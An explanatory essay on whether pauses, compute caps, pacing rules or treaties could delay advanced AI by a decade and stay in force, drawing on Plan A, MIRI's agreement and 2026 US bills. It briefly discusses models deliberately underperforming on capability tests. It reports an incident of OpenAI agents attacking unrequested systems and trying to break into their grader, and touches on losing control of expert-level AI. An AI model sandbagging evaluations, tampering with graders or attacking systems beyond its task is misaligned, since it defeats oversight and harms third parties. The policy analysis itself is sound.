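# Could restrictions delay advanced AI by a decade, and would a time-limited pause hold?

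## What would be restricted, and what counts as a delay

Most proposals to restrict AI by law or treaty target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Their supporters want to delay more dangerous systems, especially superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task), until developers know how to control them or the public has decided whether it wants them. The value of such a restriction depends on how many years it could delay the most capable systems and whether it would stay in force as planned. It could instead become a permanent ban, lapse early, or be followed by rapid progress that cancels out the delay.

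Both questions came up in a 2023 online debate hosted by the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity. Scott Alexander reported on it in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Matthew Barnett argued that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, and warned that a pause might last far longer than its planners wanted. David Manheim, who favored a pause while governments set up a regulator, was mostly convinced that a ten-year delay was possible. But he did not believe that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it had become irrelevant. Alexander also noted that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant, so the definitions have to come first.

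### What goes into a frontier model

A developer makes a frontier model in a training run, in which many thousands of specialized chips run for weeks or months to adjust the numbers that make up the model. Before the run, researchers test their ideas in smaller experiments. Both take computing power, or compute, which people measure in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). A developer uses part of its compute to serve customers. The rest is research compute, which it uses for training runs, experiments and, increasingly, AI agents that do AI research.

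Developers get better models for the same money when chips become faster and cheaper, and when researchers find methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute, called algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines both gains into one rough measure of capability. If a developer doubles its compute while better methods triple what each operation achieves, its effective compute grows sixfold. If a law then freezes the number of chips, the doubling stops. Methods can keep improving, but perhaps more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. How much this would slow them is one of the main disputes about delay.

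Chips are the easiest of these inputs to regulate because they are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and they sit in large buildings that draw a lot of power. The participants in the 2023 debate more or less agreed that a working pause would start with governments monitoring high-performance chips at home and refusing to export them to countries that did not join. A law can also limit the number of operations in a single training run.

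Restricting what happens inside a company takes more oversight. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the summer of 2026, sets out several ways to do it. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also wrote an international plan called Plan A. The group proposes that auditors with the access of privileged employees check how a company divides its compute between customers and research. Auditors could also check which models do the research, since a law might allow older models to help build new ones but forbid the newest from doing so. They would then have to examine what an AI agent is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The group thinks this is doable "with some iteration", but it worked out the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative, so its confidence is largely untested.

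Ideas are the hardest thing for a law to restrict. The AI Futures Project points out that even if a company had to spend all of its compute on outside customers, its human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply, and the company could stockpile training data before the rule took effect. Exempting safety research would also be difficult, because most research will probably mix safety with capabilities, and the company knows far more about the mix than the regulator does. The group proposes making companies publish the safety work, so that a company that slipped capabilities research into it would bear the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor.

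Alexander argued that regulators can plausibly control supercomputers, but that if chips and methods both keep improving, someone will eventually be able to train a dangerous system on a laptop. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. A restriction on compute therefore gets harder to enforce every year it lasts, unless it also slows the improvement of methods and chips.

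A government could avoid some of this by regulating results instead of inputs, such as by banning models that score above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities. But developers would then have a reason to make their models underperform on those tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this, partly by training the models further on the tested tasks to see what they can really do.

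### Pauses, caps, pacing and bans

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI. It is fixed-length if it ends on a set date, like the six-month pause that an open letter requested in March 2023. It is conditional if it ends when developers or governments meet a stated test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar commitment in 2023 to pause scaling up its models whenever scaling outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

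A cap is a legal limit on the compute a developer can use for one training run or for all of its research. In the AI Futures Project's example, a company must spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. If the customers' share were raised to 100 percent, the cap would become a pause.

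Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, though the AI Futures Project uses the word more broadly to include a temporary pause. One tool is a waiting period, a set time after a model's training during which nobody may use it to build better AI. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period at the end of November 2026 and said it could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggested nine months.

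A ban has no end date. The usual example is the statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, released in late 2025. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do the work safely, along with strong public support. Those conditions make the ban similar to a conditional pause. It differs mostly in targeting one class of future system and in how remote its conditions are.

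The labels people give their own proposals can be misleading. Amodei rejects pausing, but Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he has also called for a law that blocks "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law would impose a conditional pause on any company over the threshold.

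### Measuring a delay

The counterfactual delay from a restriction is how much later a capability arrives than it would have without the restriction. This can differ from how long the restriction lasts.

Suppose a capability is due at the start of 2030. Governments halt development from the start of 2027 to the start of 2032, and the capability arrives at the start of 2033. The pause lasts five years, but the delay is three. Developers have three years of work left when the halt begins but need only one year after it ends. The other two years' worth of progress either happens during the pause, as chips and methods improve, or comes from unusually fast work afterward. Unused capacity that builds up during a pause, in chips or methods, is called an overhang.

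Slowing work can delay a capability as much as halting it. If a law had halved the pace of the same three years of work from 2027, the work would have taken six years, and the capability would again have arrived in 2033.

A pause can also delay nothing. Most participants in the 2023 debate expected AI companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training runs. If they were right, a six-month ban on large runs would have covered a period when nobody planned to start one.

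This calculation depends on a date that nobody observes, when the capability would have arrived without the restriction. A forecaster who thought it was due in 2028 would count the same 2033 arrival as a delay of five years instead of three. The problem is worse when progress is speeding up. Many people at AI companies expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of building its successors, to make capabilities grow much faster than they do now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". AI would visibly accelerate under such a policy, but the policy would still count as a delay, possibly a long one, if capabilities would have grown explosively without it.

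The length of a delay also depends on whose capability is being measured. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Frontier AI as a whole arrives six weeks later only if no competitor reaches the same capability sooner. The same applies to countries. If one country's law holds its companies back until 2033 and a company elsewhere builds the system in 2031, the world gets the system one year later than the original date of 2030.

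The second forecast is about whether a restriction would be stable, meaning that it stays in force until it has served its purpose and that its end does not undo what it gained. A five-year pause that a new government repeals after two years fails the first condition. A pause that runs its full five years can fail the second if developers then catch up so fast that the capability arrives only a few months later than it would have without the pause. A restriction that outlasts its purpose also fails, at least for anyone who eventually wants the technology. Fixed-length pauses carry a particular risk of ending too soon, because their end date does not depend on whether the safety work is done.

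### From the 2023 letter to the bills of 2026

The modern debate began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Thousands of signatories asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The companies did not stop. Later that year, the organizers of the pause debate could not find a participant to argue for a simple six-month halt. Some wanted to pause just before dangerous systems arrived, others wanted a pause that lasted until a regulator was ready or a total stop, and a few thought any pause would backfire. Alexander called the letter a watered-down compromise that people had signed to show support for various stronger positions.

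On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI research. Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the option to slow down later and were not calling for an immediate slowdown.

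The letter is good evidence that senior people in the industry take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. By one count that Mowshowitz cites, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

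Some politicians went further. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoted each company's past promise to stop in dangerous circumstances, and told them to pause now. In early September the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026).

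Later that month, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

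His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that somebody can verify its promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
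3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also said he had seen little value in the 2023 proposal because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, so he could not see what anyone would have done with the extra time. He believed that with the models of 2026, even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels, a much shorter delay than a decade, could greatly reduce the risk.

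Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned why the plan should let the industry police itself, and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The mathematician Olle Häggström thought slowing down was not enough. After Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day waiting period to easing off the accelerator slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car.

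Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious proposals on frontier AI that existed by December 4. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

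The proposals differ most in when the government would step in. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, comes closest to restricting development itself. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, which matters because a company can use an unreleased model to help build its successor. The regulator could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

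The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to start again.

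## The case that a restriction could hold AI back for a decade

People who think a restriction could delay AI by ten years or more usually have an international agreement in mind, since a law in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to carry on. Two groups have worked out such an agreement in detail. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario in which a deal between the United States and China, called "Plan A", delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The other group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence would cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is MIRI's draft of a halt that could last for decades. The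 AI Futures Project calls this kind of halt Plan S, for "shut it all down".

Both groups claim that governments could delay superintelligence this long, mainly by controlling the supply of chips, but neither predicts that governments will agree to its plan.

### Chips as the point of control

The supply of the best chips depends on a handful of companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A single Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, as Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?*, a detailed guide to the scenario. Other important companies include Nvidia and Huawei, which design chips, and Intel and China's SMIC, which can manufacture them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the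 scenario. Alexander thinks the US and China have enough influence over all the designers and factories to decide who gets new chips.

Most existing chips are in large data centers, which are hard to hide. Alexander expects investigators to trace most of the others through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, estimated in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that large data centers hold about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI.

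If these estimates are right, the US and Chinese governments, with help from a few others such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, could control the main input to frontier AI. They could send new chips only to licensed data centers and inspect the chips that companies already have.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers (inference). Under both plans, inspectors would start by visiting data centers in person while engineers developed devices that could tell training from inference. Kokotajlo estimates that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of a new data center. Cost is therefore a minor obstacle, but the devices are not ready, and Alexander says they would take another one or two years.

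*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also concludes that there are workable ways to verify international AI agreements. It predicts severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices, particularly weapons. A limit on training mostly avoids that problem, because frontier models aren't trained on mobile devices.

### Plan A's schedule

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story to test whether it could describe every step in plausible detail. In the scenario the US government makes good choices, while other governments behave as the authors expect they really would. Hamamoto gives the fullest summary of the schedule:

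| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI agents become a second workforce in the US. Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the US election. Data centers under construction cost twice the US military budget. |
| 2029 | The US proposes a deal and China accepts. Both declare their chips and pause all new training, but keep using existing models. Most other countries join by the end of the year. |
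| 2030 | Research and training resume under shared rules. |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50 percent in one year. |
| 2033 | Fees on compute and robots fund a payment to every American adult. |
| 2034 | The world has AI compute equal to 60 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field. Governments pause further gains in capability. |
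| 2038–39 | Alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, becomes a mature science, and people begin to trust AI systems more. |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits, and developers start a careful move to superintelligence. |

Under the plan, training would stop completely for only about a year. From 2030 to 2035, AI would keep improving under a ceiling that the two governments would raise together. The plan is for most of the gains to come from more chips rather than better methods, because a government can switch off a data center but nobody can take back a leaked method. Companies would also have to publish almost all of their AI research so that competitors and auditors could see how they trained each model, though customers' use of AI would stay private.

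In the scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence by ten years compared with a race between the companies. It delays AI that matches top experts by only about five years, from late 2030 to 2035. By then AI and robots do about 85 percent of all work, measured by economic value, so Plan A is not a ten-year delay for someone who worries mainly about jobs.

The deal also has to come before AI takes over AI research. In the version without a deal, that happens in 2030, a year after the governments would have had to agree. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo's own median estimate is the end of 2028. If it happens then, a deal in 2029 would be too late to prevent it. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, which could start the slowdown earlier.

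The slowdown ends when regulators are confident that the AI systems of the time are aligned, and 2040 is only the authors' guess at when that will be. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says people should wait until 2100 if a safe route to superintelligence takes that long, but only after aligned AI systems have taken over functions such as control of nuclear weapons. Before that point, he wants the governments to finish within a decade or two, because he fears that the deal will break down, that a secret project will catch up, or that better chips and methods will make the limits unenforceable.

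### MIRI's agreement

Scher and colleagues propose holding AI near its 2025 level, with no schedule for resuming development. The US and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models.

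Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The agreement also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect, while self-driving cars and other specialized uses stay legal. The authors admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea", but they think they have no choice, because better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. Without a ban, ordinary computers would eventually be enough to build superintelligence.

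Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Officials would interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. That check would catch a new method only once somebody used it on monitored chips. A state laboratory that kept its staff and results secret could make a lot of progress before then.

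The halt would end when conditions were safe enough, but the authors don't specify an exact test. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a record of solving problems over many years and agree on which methods work. They also want strong controls on misuse, and a single international project to build the next systems under worldwide monitoring.

Scher and colleagues call the agreement "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today", meaning artificial superintelligence, and they kept that wording in the version they presented at a 2026 conference. They say it would stop being enough once a company has a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, because limits on training do nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. Governments would then have to control inference too, which would take more intrusive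 monitoring. A new approach to AI that needed far fewer chips could also defeat the agreement, and secret government data centers would weaken it.

If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, an agreement that was sufficient in 2025 may no longer be.

### Breakout time

Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is how long a party that breaks an agreement would need to build a prohibited system. To stop a cheater, other governments have to find the project and shut it down within that time.

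A rough estimate takes only division. Suppose a prohibited system needs 10²⁷ operations to train, and each H100 can do 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about half of its theoretical top speed. The training run would then take:

- about 2,000 years on 16 chips
- about 2 years on 16,000 chips
- about 12 days on 1 million chips

Governments could work backward from this to set a limit on unmonitored chips. If they needed a year to find a hidden project and another year to stop it, they could tolerate about 16,000 unmonitored chips in total. If better methods then cut the training run to 10²⁵ operations, the limit would fall to 160.

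This helps explain why MIRI chose a limit as low as 16 chips. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and a cheater could link many small sites together. A single site with 16 chips would need about two years even for a run at MIRI's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. In April 2026, MIRI published a separate study on how to catch secret training across several linked sites.

The calculation leaves out the experiments needed before a final training run, which would slow a breakout, and the theft of models and methods, which would speed it up.

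The 12-day figure matters for a government that openly quits, because it could expel the inspectors and take over the monitored data centers on its territory without having to hide any chips. Scher and colleagues recognize this problem, and write that breakout might take a decade or more if the coalition dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them. They decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI. Instead, they rely on good verification and on other governments' willingness to impose sanctions and, if those fail, to disrupt the project by other means. This might work against a small country, but it is much less convincing against the US or China, because stopping either one would depend on the other.

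### Freezing AI or advancing it slowly

The two groups disagree most about what to do with the extra time. The AI Futures Project wants AI to reach the level of top experts so that it can work on alignment. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that human researchers alone would probably not solve alignment in ten years. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do it in a few years.

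*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, argues that a well-run five-year slowdown could reduce the danger more than ten years at a low level of capability.

Scher and colleagues call this approach an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may not be able to solve alignment, and the more capable systems that could solve it are also more dangerous. The researchers would have to rely on AI systems before they had established that those systems could be trusted.

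A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* took the objection further, arguing that nobody could run millions of expert-level AI systems for years without either losing control of them or getting superintelligence much sooner than 2040. One of the plan's authors asked who would build the superintelligence, since governments would be watching all research on legal chips and a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. This reply addresses the risk from rival developers better than the risk of losing control. To keep control, the plan relies on secure data centers, constant monitoring and AI systems from different companies watching one another. Alexander agrees that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

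The AI Futures Project objects to a freeze mainly because it thinks the freeze would not last. Hamamoto quotes the group's view that even a well-run Plan S "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race". Alignment researchers would have spent the time working on weaker models, so they would have made less progress by the time the race resumed. The group is still sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better than Plan A, partly because regulators are less likely to get simple rules wrong.

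### What inspectors could miss

Under Plan A, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their holdings first. Within a year, the governments account for every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute. In the scenario, they cannot trace about 1 percent of past sales. Satellite images reveal half of the missing chips, and the governments offer cash and legal amnesty for the rest. Alexander's summary gives a slightly higher figure, with 1.5 percent of chips unaccounted for.

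One member of the team estimates that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from a hidden stock of chips.

An author commenting on Mowshowitz's post put the chance that such a project would reach expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at about 10 percent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives about 20 percent for a broader risk that includes a secret project forcing the other governments to abandon the deal. These numbers come from a model that the team does not fully trust. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" and says that many team members had different intuitions.

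Inspectors cannot count ideas the way they count chips, and Plan A makes ideas easier to get by requiring companies to publish their research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that secret projects could use about 38 percent of all progress under this rule, compared with 7 percent if governments kept the research as secret as possible. The author accepts this drawback because open research lets many more people check whether systems are safe.

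A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this was a fatal mistake. He expected researchers to find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI research. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A does include serious attempts to slow improvements in methods. Kokotajlo added that limiting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter rules if governments would support them. If such a method exists, Plan A would probably fail. MIRI's agreement might delay its discovery, but MIRI also says the agreement would fail if an approach that needs far fewer chips succeeded.

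Two governments with complete information about the same research could still disagree about whether the next training run is safe enough to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, criticizes the plan for having no procedure to settle such a dispute before the two sides start threatening to destroy each other's data centers. Kokotajlo imagines a less formal arrangement, with hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact, much as the US and the Soviet Union coordinated their war effort in the 1940s. But those governments had a common enemy, which the US and China would have only if both stayed convinced that superintelligence was a threat to them.

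### The danger of a breakdown

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* presents the collapse of the deal as a bigger worry than secret projects. One of the writer's colleagues puts the chance that an international slowdown will break down or seriously degrade within ten years at about 50 percent.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson makes the strongest case that Plan A could leave the world worse off than no deal at all. Under Plan A, the world's AI compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, the burst would be about 25 times faster than in 2030, and progress that would have taken a year could take two weeks. If it failed in 2040, the burst would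 be about 600 times faster than in 2030, and the same progress could take less than a day.

The proposed solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". The US would build its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centers rather than let its rival capture them. Each would also keep a smaller reserve of chips in storage, so both could return to roughly their positions before the deal.

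Davidson doubts that the governments would destroy each other's data centers in response to cheating. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. The same fear would make China hesitate to destroy American data centers after the US cheated, since it would lose its own in return, and even a few days' hesitation might be too long. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop a quick recovery, and by the 2030s that would be most of the physical economy. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* agrees that without reliable preparations for destroying the compute, the plan could easily lead to more risk than no slowdown.

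Davidson would rather freeze the construction of chips and data centers and let methods improve slowly. Governments could add compute later, but they would find it very hard to destroy data centers that had become valuable. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favored a similar plan and guessed that tight limits on compute alone would often cause a delay of 15 to 30 years. The commenter gave no calculation, so the guess is weak evidence that such a long delay is possible.

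### Political will

Neither plan has the political support it needs. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the US and China were not worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and building up to the full agreement. Some people fear the power this agreement would give governments to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that without it, one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made.

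The US and China may struggle to find terms they would both accept. Mowshowitz's post relays the objection that China would refuse a deal that kept it behind, while the US would insist on staying ahead. In the scenario, the US share of the world's AI compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent, which is a large concession from the leading country. Mowshowitz thinks a deal would be difficult but points to the lockdowns and cash payments of the COVID-19 pandemic, which had also seemed politically impossible until governments adopted them. However, a government could order a lockdown without first getting a rival to agree to inspections.

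The authors do not expect Plan A to happen. Hamamoto reports that five of them put its chances at between 3 and 15 percent, and they all think a race at close to full speed is the most likely outcome. Rodriguez and Cox put the chances of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Even at 20 percent, a 50 percent chance of breakdown or serious decline within ten years leaves only about a 10 percent chance that governments adopt such a deal and keep it in good order for a decade.

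## The case that restrictions would buy only months or a few years

Skeptics of long delays mostly accept that governments could take control of the best chips. They doubt this would be enough for long, because computing keeps getting cheaper, researchers keep finding better methods, and countries outside an agreement keep working on AI. Even Matthew Barnett, who argued in the 2023 debate that a ten-year delay was possible, used simple arithmetic to explain why a ban gets harder to sustain.

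### Cheaper computing

Barnett imagined an international ban that raised the cost of producing computer hardware by 1,000 percent, so that a $1,000 chip would cost $11,000. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Reversing an elevenfold increase takes about three and a half halvings, so ordinary hardware progress would cancel it in about seven to ten years. People around the world could then afford the training runs that the ban had made too expensive.

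Taken alone, this calculation supports restrictions more than it first appears to. If chips cost 11 times as much at every date but keep getting cheaper at the old rate, they reach any given price seven to ten years late. A developer with a fixed budget would be set back most of a decade, which is the delay that supporters of a ban hope for.

The delay is shorter if methods also improve. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that in computer vision, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. If methods improved at that rate while hardware halved in price every two and a half years, the cost of a given capability would fall by a factor of 3.3 each year. An elevenfold increase in chip prices would then delay a given capability by only two years. An older projection by CNAS, a Washington think tank, had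 the cost of training a model to a given capability falling about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold each year, which implies a slightly shorter delay.

Nobody knows how far costs would fall. Barnett used the human brain as a guide, since it runs on about 12 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms. Starting from an estimate of the brain's computing power by Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk who now works at Anthropic, he reckoned that about 10²⁴ operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That many operations cost around $1 million in 2023, and MIRI's proposed ban would begin at training runs of that size. The brain is good evidence that such efficient intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show when researchers will learn how to build it.

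Barnett calculates the effect of a ban as if it were a tax. Under the agreements MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose, governments would ration chips, so even a rich buyer might find none for sale. Governments that controlled the factories could also stop chips from improving, and the price would no longer halve on schedule. Barnett thought better methods came mostly from small experiments and ideas researchers share online, and that halting them would require worldwide monitoring of what people normally regard as free speech.

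### A limit that weakens every year

Better methods also weaken any fixed limit on the size of a training run. MIRI estimates that they cut the necessary compute by two-thirds each year, so a run of the same size can do what took three times as much compute a year earlier. If that rate held for ten years, a permitted run could do what would have taken 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as much compute at the start.

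The table applies this to a limit of 10²⁴ operations. It also gives the lower limit that would keep capability where it was and how long a run of that size would take on one H100 chip doing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second.

| Years after the limit begins | What a run of 10²⁴ operations is worth in the original methods | Limit needed to hold capability constant | Time to reach the lower limit on one H100 |
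|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 11 years |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.5 years |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 48 days |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 5 hours |

DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the compute that MIRI's ban would allow, would fit under the limit after about 15 months.

Supporters of a limit reply that governments can lower it over time, and that efficiency gains would probably slow once researchers had fewer chips for experiments and fewer people were doing the work. Lowering the limit isn't enough if progress continues at full speed, because by the tenth year governments would have to police anything that one chip could do in an afternoon.

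The two replies are much stronger together. If research ran at a quarter of its former speed, ten years would bring only two and a half years' worth of gains, about a sixteenfold improvement. To cancel that out, governments would have to lower the limit to about 6 × 10²² operations, which would still take one chip two years to perform. Inspectors could plausibly enforce that limit. Whether a limit lasts three years or thirty therefore depends heavily on how much research slows when chips are scarce.

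Even the historical rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, the central estimate gives an efficiency gain of about 33,000 times, and the interval runs from about 380 times to 17 million times. A government that fixed a compute limit for a decade would therefore have very little idea how capable the systems it permitted would become.

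Carlsmith used the 8-month figure to estimate how soon a cheater could catch up with a leading developer that had stopped. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute would need a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Plan A warns of a secret project with about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. By the same arithmetic, that project would match those companies' pre-deal models in a little over three years.

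These figures assume that the cheater obtains better methods as fast as the whole AI industry did before the pause. A small project is unlikely to discover them that quickly, as Carlsmith recognizes, but it could steal them or copy them from published research.

### The reward for breaking ranks

Barnett compared a country that defects from an AI ban to a tax haven. Governments share an interest in taxing capital, but any country that sets a low rate attracts money from the others. Tax havens have survived several international attempts to eliminate them because each one profits from staying one. Barnett expected the reward for defecting on AI to be far larger. AI can substitute for human labor, so a country that developed it alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He concluded that without a world government, frontier development would probably continue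 somewhere even if individual countries paused.

The comparison works better for some countries than for others. A small island can become a tax haven by passing a law, but it can't produce frontier AI without many thousands of chips from a supply chain that other governments control. For now, mainly the US and China could profit from defecting. More countries could join them if costs fall as far as Barnett expected.

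Carlsmith also questions whether defection would be rational for the US and China. In his example, the US faces a 50 percent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent risk if China does. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is 10 percent. If China is racing, the US has a good reason to race too. But if China is holding back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and the benefits of being first might not justify that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

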